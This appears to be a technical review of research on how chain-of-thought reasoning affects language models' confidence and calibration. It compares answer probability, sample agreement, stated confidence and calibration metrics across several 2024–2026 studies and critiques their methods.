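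They found that starting beliefs predicted the changes in belief across many models, in forecasting, contested opinions and the review of academic papers. They call this belief entrenchment. Independent random errors in the judge's scores would lower the slope between starting belief and change, so they can't explain a positive slope. A positive slope could arise if the judge scores firm concluding sentences as stronger belief. In either case, the average belief after reasoning need not equal the belief before it.

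Estimating the entropy over traces also introduces error. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) uses 16 sampled continuations and notes that the resulting entropy is biased. The estimate is too low on average, by about 0.05 bits in the 60/40 example. A worse problem is that small samples often miss rare answers. A set of ten traces has a 60 per cent chance of missing an answer whose probability is 5 per cent.

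### Reasoning about images

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compared the two kinds of confidence in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They asked Gemma 3 4B, InternVL3 9B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, either to answer directly or to reason first. They also ran Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version of the 8B model trained to reason. They tested the models on four datasets. OK-VQA asks about photographs and requires outside knowledge, MathVista poses mathematical problems with figures, and MMMU-Pro-Vision contains expert-level exam questions. Oxford-IIIT Pet, which asks for the breed of a cat or dog, was a control on which reasoning should hardly help. They measured agreement by sampling ten outputs per input and taking the share that matched the most common answer.

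The main question was whether confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The prediction rejection ratio measures this by how quickly the error rate falls when the least confident answers are discarded first. It is 1 if all the wrong answers are discarded before any correct ones, and 0 if the order is no better than random. The table gives this ratio for Qwen3-VL-8B, where "probability" means the probability of the full answer.

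| Dataset | Probability, direct | Probability, prompted reasoning | Probability, Thinking model | Agreement, direct | Agreement, prompted reasoning | Agreement, Thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| OK-VQA | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| MathVista | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

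On MathVista, prompted reasoning raised accuracy from 64 to 70 per cent. The Thinking model reached 80 per cent, but its answer probabilities no longer gave any useful indication of which answers were right. Prompted reasoning made the probability a worse guide to correctness in all sixteen combinations of model and dataset, but made agreement a better guide in twelve of them.

All four models were exceptions on the pet photographs, so Welch and colleagues' description of agreement as "robust" is a little strong. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probability of the direct answer was also a better guide than agreement after reasoning on both the pets and OK-VQA. Prompted reasoning lowered accuracy on both datasets by three to four points. If reasoning doesn't help with a task, skipping it may give better answers and more reliable confidence estimates.

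Calibration, the match between confidence and the rate of correct answers, changed in a similar way. The answer probability had the smallest calibration error of three measures in 13 of 16 cases without reasoning, while agreement had the smallest in 13 of 16 with reasoning.

A measure can sample many traces and still miss the disagreement between them. Welch and colleagues tested one that samples ten outputs and averages −log p of each answer given its own trace. With reasoning, this estimates H(A | Q, R), which leaves out uncertainty about which trace the model will produce. In the 60/40 example, it would be about 0.08 bits even if the ten traces split six to four. This measure also mostly became a worse guide after reasoning, though for the Thinking model on MMMU-Pro-Vision it did better than agreement.

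### Implicit answer conditioning

Welch and colleagues attribute the loss to what they call implicit answer conditioning. As a trace converges on a conclusion, the answer becomes easy to predict from the text, so its final probability mostly reflects consistency with the trace. In one of their examples, a model misreads a length of 2 inches as 3 inches, both with and without reasoning. The probability of "3 inches" rises during the trace and ends higher than it was for the direct answer.

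If this account is right, confidence should rise about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. On MathVista, Welch and colleagues tracked the probability of the eventual answer through Qwen3-VL-8B's traces, and the curves for correct and incorrect answers nearly coincided. Equal rises alone would not change how answers rank by confidence, so the ranking more likely worsens because probabilities approach a ceiling. Answers with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 without an explanation may both end above 0.99 with one, and the small differences that remain could depend on how plainly each trace stated its conclusion.

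Welch and colleagues tested this more directly by masking the predicted answer in traces from Qwen3-VL-8B. They replaced every exact occurrence of the answer with a mask marker and recomputed its probability. Accuracy could not change because the answer stayed fixed. On the 3,900 OK-VQA examples whose traces contained the predicted answer, masking raised the rejection ratio from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for the direct answer. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

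On MathVista, masking the answer raised the ratio from 0.12 to 0.20, still far below the direct answer's 0.52, and random masking lowered it to −0.03. Explicit mentions of the answer thus account for nearly all of the loss on OK-VQA but only about a fifth on MathVista. This difference is plausible because a mathematical trace can determine the result through its last equation without writing it out, while an OK-VQA trace averages only about 49 tokens, so it contains little else that points to the answer. Masking may also have improved the ranking because it removes the predicted answer but leaves any rival answers in the text, which would lower confidence most when the trace had considered an alternative.

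In every dataset and model that Welch and colleagues prompted to reason, the answer's probability also tended to be higher when the trace mentioned the answer more often, even among wrong answers. Agreement across explanations was almost unrelated to the number of mentions. In a more extreme test, they had Qwen3-VL-8B reason about and answer each of 200 MathVista problems several times within the same conversation, with all its earlier text still in context. After the first round, the answer's probability rose almost to one and stayed there, although the model's accuracy did not improve.

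The length of the trace is unlikely to explain the rise. Longer traces went with lower confidence on every measure, even after Welch and colleagues controlled for whether the answer was correct. But models write more on harder questions, so the correlation doesn't show that adding text to a given trace would lower confidence.

The signal collapses further in some models than in others. Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, asked models 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects appeared in photographs, and tested how well answer entropy distinguished a false "yes" from a correct one. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.90 in its ordinary version and 0.49 in its Thinking version. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which also writes out its reasoning,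 still scored 0.72. The last two scores are rough because they rest on only 34 and 35 false answers.

Singal attributes the collapse to the conditional entropy H(A | Q, R) falling almost to zero, as in the 60/40 example. The average entropy of the reasoning tokens was a better guide than the answer's entropy, with scores of 0.65 for the Qwen model and 0.76 for GLM, so some of the uncertainty was evidently still visible while the models were writing.

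### Why agreement holds up, and when it fails

Suppose 95 per cent of traces reach the same answer on an easy question, and 60 per cent do on a hard one. After any single trace, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.99 on both questions, so that probability no longer shows which question was hard, but the agreement rate still does. The difference arises while the model generates the trace. Sampling new traces repeats that step, whereas the answer token comes after it.

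Text models show the same pattern in a more extreme form. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from Qwen2.5-7B on each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, which have four options each. For samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their question, Bahuguna compared the log probability of the chosen letter with that of the next best letter. The median gap was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one, so the model was just as committed to its answer in these samples as in the rest. Bahuguna fixed the thresholds for this test in advance and ran it on 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used.

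When Bahuguna pooled all the questions, the gap exceeded 10 nats in 82 per cent of correct samples and 76 per cent of incorrect ones. Within a single question, the difference disappeared, at −1.4 percentage points with an interval from −5.0 to 2.1. The answer's probability therefore helped slightly in identifying the questions on which the model did well, but gave no detectable help in choosing between traces that disagreed. Bahuguna tested only one small model, which had not been trained to reason at length.

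Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on and off. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training cannot explain differences between them. Althoubi ran the 8B and 32B versions and four other models eight times on each of 1,171 problems. The entropy of the eight answers predicted errors well in every model, with AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.88. The AUROC for the entropy of the answer tokens ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 within a single model, depending on the benchmark.

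Agreement did not improve with reasoning here, although it usually had for Welch and colleagues. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, its AUROC was 0.95 for the 8B model with reasoning off and 0.92 with it on. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, it fell from 0.87 to 0.81, and the 32B model showed similar drops. This may be because the Qwen3 models probably still write out some working with reasoning off, since the length of their output predicted their errors on mathematics. The direct answers in Welch and colleagues' study had no working, so ten samples could vary only in the answer itself.

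Agreement across samples is a better sign of correctness when wrong answers differ from one another. Reasoning makes them more alike, so a wrong consensus becomes more likely when the model errs. Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question are identical. Turning reasoning on raised it in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8B model on MATH-500. This might be because the problems a model still gets wrong after reasoning are ones with a single tempting mistake. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that each model got wrong at least twice in both modes, and the increase appeared in all nine cases with enough data. However, reasoning also made errors much less frequent, reducing the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct from 37 to 14 per cent on average.

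*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) studies cases where a model gives the same wrong answer across samples. The entropy over all traces, H(A | Q), measures the model's uncertainty about what it will answer, so it is near zero in these cases and agreement gives no warning of the error.

High agreement on a wrong answer can be common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was positive in every condition but only between 0.20 and 0.59. When at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA question, the majority was still wrong 48 per cent of the time. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, it was wrong 39 per cent of the time without chain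 of thought and 28 per cent with it. These are old models and the participants wrote their own prompts, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems. They do show that accuracy can be far lower than agreement when a model finds the questions hard.

### Averaging over explanations

An earlier method combined both kinds of confidence. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, treated each explanation as turning the model into a slightly different classifier, and averaged the answer distributions of these classifiers. They sampled five explanations per question and asked the model whether each one followed from the question. The probability of "true" became that explanation's weight, ρ:

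p(a | q) = Σ ρₙ p(a | q, eₙ) / Σ ρₙ

The weights are meant to discount worthless explanations that would still make the model confident. Becker and Soatto's example is "the answer is always (a)", which would produce a near-certain answer to any question. Suppose three explanations support 12 and two support 18, each giving its answer a probability of 0.99. With equal weights, the probability of 12 is 0.60. If the model gives each explanation for 12 a weight of 0.9 and each one for 18 a weight of 0.3, the probability of 12 rises to 0.81.

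The tests used five multiple-choice datasets on common sense, popular misconceptions, medicine, law and physics. For GPT-4 Turbo, the method's average AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.80 for both agreement and the probability of a direct answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method's average AUROC was only about 0.01 higher than that of agreement, and its calibration was worse. Explanations written before the answer worked better than those written after it, with average AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.77 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

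Most of the benefit seems to come from the averaging. When Becker and Soatto gave all explanations equal weight, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.805 over the five datasets, against 0.811 for the full method. With at most 250 questions per dataset, that difference is too small to show that the weights helped. Averaging also helps less when a model ends each trace with almost all the probability on that trace's conclusion, as in most of Bahuguna's samples, because averaging the distributions then gives practically the same result as counting votes.

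Later methods keep the average over traces but use it differently. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) averages the support for each answer over sampled traces and then raises the averages to a power. With a power of 4, probabilities of 0.598 and 0.402 become about 0.83 and 0.17. As the power grows, the method approaches always picking the leading answer, as self-consistency does. Sharpening is meant to choose better answers, and reading the sharpened probability as confidence would exaggerate the model's certainty. *TrAC* (2026) mainly estimates uncertainty from one complete trace and a short follow-up probe, which takes much less computation than sampling many traces. If several traces are available, a second version combines the single-trace features with the leading answer's share of the votes and the entropy of the votes.

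Althoubi tested seven schemes for weighting votes by confidence on five benchmarks, using eight combinations of model and reasoning mode. None of the schemes did significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of the 280 tests. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5 per cent of the time.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) weights votes using the traces instead of the answer tokens. It cuts each trace off partway, has the model rewrite the rest, and gives more weight to answers that reappear. Correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones. Across five reasoning models and four mathematics and science benchmarks, voting weighted this way matched the accuracy at which majority voting levels off, using a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. Bahuguna points out that this signal also works among traces on the same question, where the probability of the answer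 token had not helped.

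## How much explanations raise confidence, and whether the rise is deserved

Sampling many explanations takes a lot of computation, so most users see one explanation and one answer. If the explanation makes the model more confident, the rise is deserved to the extent that accuracy rises too. Suppose average confidence goes from 0.70 to 0.90. If accuracy goes from 0.65 to 0.85, confidence still exceeds it by 0.05, so the model is no more overconfident than before. If accuracy stays at 0.65, the gap grows to 0.25.

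### Direct and reasoned answers in seven models

Fu and colleagues made this comparison on MMLU, a set of more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They tested five open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both prompts included the same sample problem about the average speed of a car, but only the reasoning prompt worked out the distance and speed before giving the letter of the answer. With reasoning, the average probability of the chosen letter rose in all seven models, and accuracy generally rose too.

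The probability rose more for wrong answers than for right ones, so better accuracy can't account for all of the rise. The larger rise for wrong answers could occur even if explanations are no more persuasive when they are wrong, because models give their wrong answers lower probabilities to begin with, which leaves more room to rise. For example, adding 1.5 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.90 to 0.98 and one of 0.65 to 0.89. The wrong answers also come from partly different questions under the two prompts, because reasoning corrects some answers and introduces errors in others.

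Confidence rose in almost every subject. The largest rises were mostly in the sciences and seemed to accompany larger gains in accuracy. The rise was least justified in subjects such as history and moral disputes, where reasoning barely changed accuracy and often lowered it, yet the models became much more confident in their wrong answers.

Fu and colleagues compare this to the finding that explaining an answer makes people more confident in it, for which they cite a 1991 article by the psychologist D. J. Koehler. They ran no experiments with people and offer the comparison only as an analogy. It should be read only as one, because a person's confidence is a judgement, while the probability of an answer letter is a prediction of the next token, and the two could rise for quite different reasons.

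### Calibration error and the Brier score

To find out whether confidence matches accuracy, researchers often use the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. They then average the sizes of these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

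Suppose a model gives 60 of 100 answers a confidence of 0.95 and gets 48 of them right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.65 and gets 26 right. Confidence is 0.15 higher than accuracy in the first group and equal to it in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

A low ECE can hide useless confidence scores. A model that gives every answer 0.7 and is right 70 per cent of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence never helps anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. The Brier score penalizes this. It is the average squared distance between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

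Brier = average of (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. An answer given with 0.95 confidence has a squared error of 0.0025 if it is right and about 0.90 if it is wrong. The model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time scores 0.21. The score also tends to improve when a model gets more answers right, so a better score doesn't prove better calibration.

Another version of the Brier score sums the squared errors over all the options and ranges from 0 to 2. Fu and colleagues appear to use this version, so their scores are comparable with each other but not with those of every other study. The table shows each value with the direct prompt and then with the reasoning prompt. "Same answer" covers only the questions on which both prompts led to the same option.

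| Model | ECE, all questions | ECE, same answer | Brier, all questions | Brier, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.21 | 0.51 → 0.60 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 → 0.29 | 0.06 → 0.21 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.29 | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.56 → 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.39 → 0.41 |
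| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.62 | 0.41 → 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.12 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.37 | 0.27 → 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.09 | 0.28 → 0.22 | 0.17 → 0.17 |

Across all questions, ECE rose for five of the seven models. It fell for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, presumably because their accuracy rose more than their confidence. The rise in their confidence was deserved overall, and the warning about overconfidence applies more to the five open models.

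On questions that a model answered the same way under both prompts, expected calibration error (ECE) rose for all seven models. Accuracy on these questions is the same under both prompts, so only confidence can differ. Since these models are mostly overconfident, the increase in ECE roughly equals the increase in average confidence, which is about 0.15 for the two Llama models but only 0.02 for Gemma and the two OpenAI models.

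The comparison doesn't establish Fu and colleagues' conclusion that the presence of reasoning itself drives the overconfidence. It leaves out every question on which reasoning changed the answer, which is where reasoning is most likely to justify a rise in confidence. The remaining questions are probably easier than average, because an option that a model chooses both with and without reasoning is more likely to be right. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the reasoning steps from the effect of having any text that favours an option. Filler, or an argument for a randomly chosen option, might have raised the probability too, but Fu and colleagues tested neither.

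### Entropy and wording

In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that entropy also falls substantially with reasoning. They gave six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, four worked examples with or without reasoning, and measured entropy on three tasks with fixed answers. AQuA has five-option mathematical word problems, and Sports has yes-or-no common-sense questions. In Coin Flip, the model must work out whether a coin is still heads up after some people have flipped it and others have not. Correct answers had lower entropy than incorrect ones.

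Yang and colleagues computed entropy over the whole vocabulary, so part of the fall in entropy may come from format. With reasoning, the models also gave higher probabilities to the words "answer is", which are the same whichever answer follows. This is probably because the worked examples taught the models how to end a reply, although Yang and colleagues interpret it as greater certainty about the decision. Without calibration figures, the results also don't show whether the extra confidence was deserved.

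Particular phrases might also raise confidence. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, counted short phrases in the reasoning of nine models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions, then fitted a regression to predict the probability of the chosen option from those counts. In a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, confidence was higher after reasoning that contained words such as "looking" and "option", and lower after reasoning that contained "stuck" and "perhaps". The same phrase often went with higher confidence in one model and lower in another, so the results don't support a general list of phrases to avoid.

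This correlation could arise because hard questions produce both hesitant wording and low confidence. Ozaki and colleagues therefore had each model answer again while avoiding the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. The ECE fell in seven of the nine models, which they take as evidence of a causal effect. But the ECE also fell in five of the nine when they told the models to use those phrases. If the phrases caused overconfidence, it should have risen. Perhaps any new instruction about wording changes the reasoning enough to shift calibration.

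The largest improvement in calibration is misleading. In the DeepSeek model distilled into Llama, avoiding the phrases cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.245 to 0.079, but accuracy fell from 62 to 25 per cent, about what guessing would give, and the Brier score got worse. The model was well calibrated mainly because it had low confidence in answers that were mostly wrong.

### Longer reasoning and hypothesis lock-in

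If an explanation raises confidence, a longer one might raise it further. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes a mechanism for this called hypothesis lock-in. In this account, a language model first samples a hypothesis about the answer, then writes reasoning conditioned on it. Each new token is likely to support the hypothesis, and as support accumulates, later tokens become more likely to support it too. The model then reports higher confidence the more support the text contains. This resembles implicit answer conditioning, except that the conclusion comes before the reasoning.

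Under these assumptions, reasoning never changes whether the answer is right, because the first hypothesis drawn determines the answer. If that hypothesis is right 60 per cent of the time and confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.95, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0.10 to 0.35. The mathematics is correct, but the result mostly restates the assumptions, which don't hold for a model that notices an error and switches to another answer.

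To test the idea, Hiremath and Hiremath gave 47 trap questions to Llama 3.1 8B. One asks whether all C are A, given that all A are B and all B are C. The instructions ranged from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. Afterwards the model stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. In the table, average confidence is the reported accuracy plus the reported overconfidence gap.

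| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

Confidence was already 0.95 without reasoning and rose by only 0.03 with it, while accuracy rose by 28 percentage points. This halved the overconfidence gap between confidence and accuracy. Lock-in would have left accuracy unchanged and widened the gap, so the average results are evidence against it.

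The claim that calibration drifts rests on the expected calibration error (ECE), which rises and then falls. These values can't be right if they describe the same answers as the reported gap between confidence and accuracy. ECE averages the absolute gap in each confidence bin, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap, yet the paper reports an ECE of 0.044 and a gap of 0.493. Only 42 per cent of all replies contained a usable answer and confidence, and an unsure model may be more likely to hedge in words and be excluded from the data. A larger Llama model answered only without reasoning, so its results provide no evidence about reasoning budgets.

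Lock-in may still describe some individual traces. In one case, the model gave the same wrong answer to a syllogism with full confidence, both when it answered directly and after brief reasoning. But the repeated error could equally come from a misunderstanding that would recur in a fresh attempt.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, also report that longer reasoning causes overconfidence, but they measured bias in how a model judges other people's certainty. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from reports by the UN's climate panel and asked it how confident the panel's scientists were in each, from low to very high. As the thinking budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's overestimate of the scientists' confidence rose from 6 to 21 per cent. The model never rated its confidence in its own answers, and it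 could have been quite unsure that "high" was the right label.

### When stated confidence becomes more accurate

Some kinds of reasoning make confidence more accurate. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary models from the same families. All the models wrote out their steps and then rated their confidence in one of ten bands. Across six datasets, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, have results that are identical to the last digit, so one set is probably a copying error. With both models excluded, the count is 21 of 24.

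On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, a distilled DeepSeek model got 73 per cent right and the ordinary Qwen2.5 model got 72 per cent, so better accuracy does not explain the difference in calibration. The DeepSeek model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.04, against 0.13 for Qwen2.5, which put more than 80 per cent of its answers in the top two confidence bands.

Yoon and colleagues then edited the DeepSeek model's traces and had it rate its confidence again. When they removed the alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer, the ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.04 to 0.16, about the same as with no reasoning (0.15), although accuracy hardly changed. This is fairly strong evidence that the content of an explanation matters, because the edited traces still led to the same conclusions. Another model, GPT-4.1, made the edits, but the researchers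 checked 100 examples of each edit and found that over 90 per cent met their requirements.

Removing hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" worsened calibration, raising the ECE to 0.11, but it helped the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, raising the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.84. Hedges may therefore lower confidence in general without marking the answers that deserve doubt. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In 15,282 traces from 15 models, training models to think made them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these acknowledgements often had no relation to whether the answer was right. In some cases they did accompany more errors, as useful hedges would.

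### Why both findings can hold

The two main studies measured different quantities. In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, the model answers "Cleisthenes" wherever they cut the trace. Its stated confidence rises when the trace adds a supporting fact and falls when it mentions Pericles as an alternative. By the end, the name may have a probability close to one because the trace has settled on it. The stated confidence is instead an estimate of whether the name is right, and the alternatives in the trace are useful evidence for that.

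Fu and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning in ordinary models, while Yoon and colleagues mainly compared two styles of reasoning. Yoon and colleagues also cut off the traces of ordinary and reasoning models at regular intervals on a set of factual questions. In the ordinary models, the Brier score for stated confidence was best before any reasoning and worse at the end, in line with what Fu and colleagues found for probabilities. In the reasoning models, the score improved fairly steadily.

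The style of reasoning therefore seems to matter as much as the measure. An explanation that lists only points in favour of one answer gives the model little reason to lower its rating. Special training may not be necessary, since ordinary models also became better calibrated when Yoon and colleagues put three of the DeepSeek model's traces in the prompt as examples. The ECE of GLM-4 on TriviaQA, for instance, fell from 0.15 to 0.03. But adding "Wait," to make reasoning models continue did not reliably improve calibration further, so length alone is unlikely to be the cause.

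*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found a similar split on problems with several correct solutions. With short reasoning, confidence stayed high as the problems became harder and the models missed more of the solutions, but with long reasoning, confidence fell.

Asking for a rating does not always solve the problem, however. Welch and colleagues asked their vision-language models whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as the measure of confidence. Reasoning sometimes made this measure a better guide to whether the answer was correct and sometimes a worse one, while the probability of the answer itself tended to become a worse guide.

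A rise in confidence is also not necessarily a fault, because the right level changes once the model has written its reasoning. As *CALIBER* (2026) points out, confidence before reasoning should estimate how likely the model is to solve the problem, and confidence afterwards should estimate how likely this particular answer is to be right. If a model solves a problem in 60 per cent of its reasoning traces, a confidence of 0.6 is well calibrated beforehand. Afterwards, 0.95 may be right if the model checked its result, and 0.2 may be right if the trace ended in a guess.

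### Newer and larger models

Most of these models are small or old by current standards. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model gave a letter and a probability from 0 to 100 that it was right. Three of the 15 were OpenAI's GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort. The table gives averages over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

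| GPT-5 effort | Accuracy | Brier (0 to 1) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.749 ± 0.017 | 0.141 ± 0.016 | 0.078 ± 0.027 |
| Standard | 0.766 ± 0.022 | 0.117 ± 0.006 | 0.067 ± 0.010 |
| High | 0.758 ± 0.005 | 0.121 ± 0.010 | 0.076 ± 0.019 |

The Brier score improved from low to standard effort by somewhat more than the variation between runs, but did not improve further at high effort. The ECE hardly changed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that reasoning effort predicts calibration quality, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one small improvement. GPT-5 reasons even at low effort, so these results do not compare reasoning with answering directly.

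Other results from 2026 are similarly modest. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) tests models on an interactive image task. More reasoning slightly improved the calibration of GPT-5.4 and its Mini version, but the gain levelled off between medium and high effort, and both models remained overconfident. *TRAPSBench* (2026) uses questions about videos, some of which the footage can't answer. Thinking made Gemini 2.5 Flash better at declining those questions, by 4 to 13 percentage points, but reducing the reasoning budget of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed its calibration score.

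GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also still state high confidence in wrong answers, with an average above 0.91 for each model in *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026). These studies don't show whether Fu and colleagues' result holds for such models, because testing that would require the probabilities of the answers themselves, with and without reasoning.

It is also unclear to what extent stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Each model later chose whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four non-reasoning models, the ratings usually predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by up to 0.26 in AUROC.

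Ratings could predict a model's choice to give or withhold an answer better than they predict correctness even if they were genuine estimates of correctness, provided that the model withheld every answer with a low rating. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating explained by the answer's calibrated probability. The remainder still predicted the choice but barely predicted correctness. Ratings also predicted the choice better than correctness in four reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120B and Kimi K2. A higher rating after an explanation may therefore partly reflect a greater readiness to stand by the answer, whether or not the explanation has made it more likely to be right.

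## When the answer settles during a reasoning trace

Comparing a model's confidence before and after its reasoning shows how much confidence rose, but not when. It might rise a little with each sentence or almost all at once. If it jumps, the sentences after the jump may have had no effect on the answer. Researchers who force an answer after every sentence usually find a jump, often near the middle of the trace. Sampling continuations instead shows a more gradual rise on at least one kind of puzzle.

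### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues tested three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B) on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They forced each model to answer before it began reasoning and again after every sentence of its reasoning.

They sorted the cuts into three stages, using a threshold halfway between the model's confidence without reasoning, p₀, and its confidence after the full trace, pₙ:

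τ = p₀ + ½ (pₙ − p₀)

If confidence is no higher than τ, the cut is a no-guess. Above τ, it is a final guess if the forced answer matches the one the model gives after the full trace, and a mid-guess if it does not. The commitment boundary is the sentence that brings the largest single rise in confidence. Here is an invented trace that ends in the answer 18, with a τ of 0.54:

| Sentences kept | Forced answer | Its probability | Probability of 18 | Stage |
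|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.10 | 0.02 | No-guess |
| 1 | 7 | 0.15 | 0.03 | No-guess |
| 2 | 32 | 0.70 | 0.04 | Mid-guess |
| 3 | 32 | 0.30 | 0.10 | No-guess |
| 4 | 18 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Final guess |
| 5 | 18 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Final guess |

The boundary is the fourth sentence. How sharp it looks depends on the choice of probability, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Its main definition uses the probability of whichever answer leads, while an appendix uses the probability of the final answer's first token. In the example, the largest rise is 1.2 times the next largest under the main definition and about 14 times under the appendix's.

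Across 3,119 gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500 problems, the largest rise in the answer's probability was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. A steady change in log-odds can look sudden when expressed as a probability, because probabilities move slowly near 0 and 1 and fastest in between, but that is unlikely to explain this ratio. If the log-odds rose by one with each sentence, the probability might go from 0.12 to 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, and the two largest rises would be equal. So the jump in forced answers is probably real, at least for this model on these problems.

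The boundary's position varied widely between models. Gemma often reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent, depending on the dataset.

These figures describe a selected set of traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model's direct answer was already correct, and kept the rest only if reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. Every remaining trace therefore contains a large rise, though it need not happen in one sentence. The filter also removes nearly all traces that ended in a wrong answer. The results therefore can't show how common a sharp boundary is among all traces.

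Even within this selection, many traces had more than one jump. Of 4,366 gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500, 59 per cent had no mid-guess, 26 per cent had one and 15 per cent had more than one. On the logic puzzles, 139 of the 187 traces in a similar comparison had two or three. Traces with more mid-guesses were also longer. On the puzzles, the median length was about 1,100 tokens for traces with one mid-guess and 7,000 for those with four.

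Scalena and colleagues treat mid-guesses as hypotheses that the model considers and later revises, but some could be intermediate results. For example, a model that has just calculated that a triangle's base is 12 may well output 12 if it must answer at once. On MATH-500, the mid-guesses in two traces of the same problem had a median overlap of 71 per cent, which would be natural if both traces went through the same steps of a standard solution.

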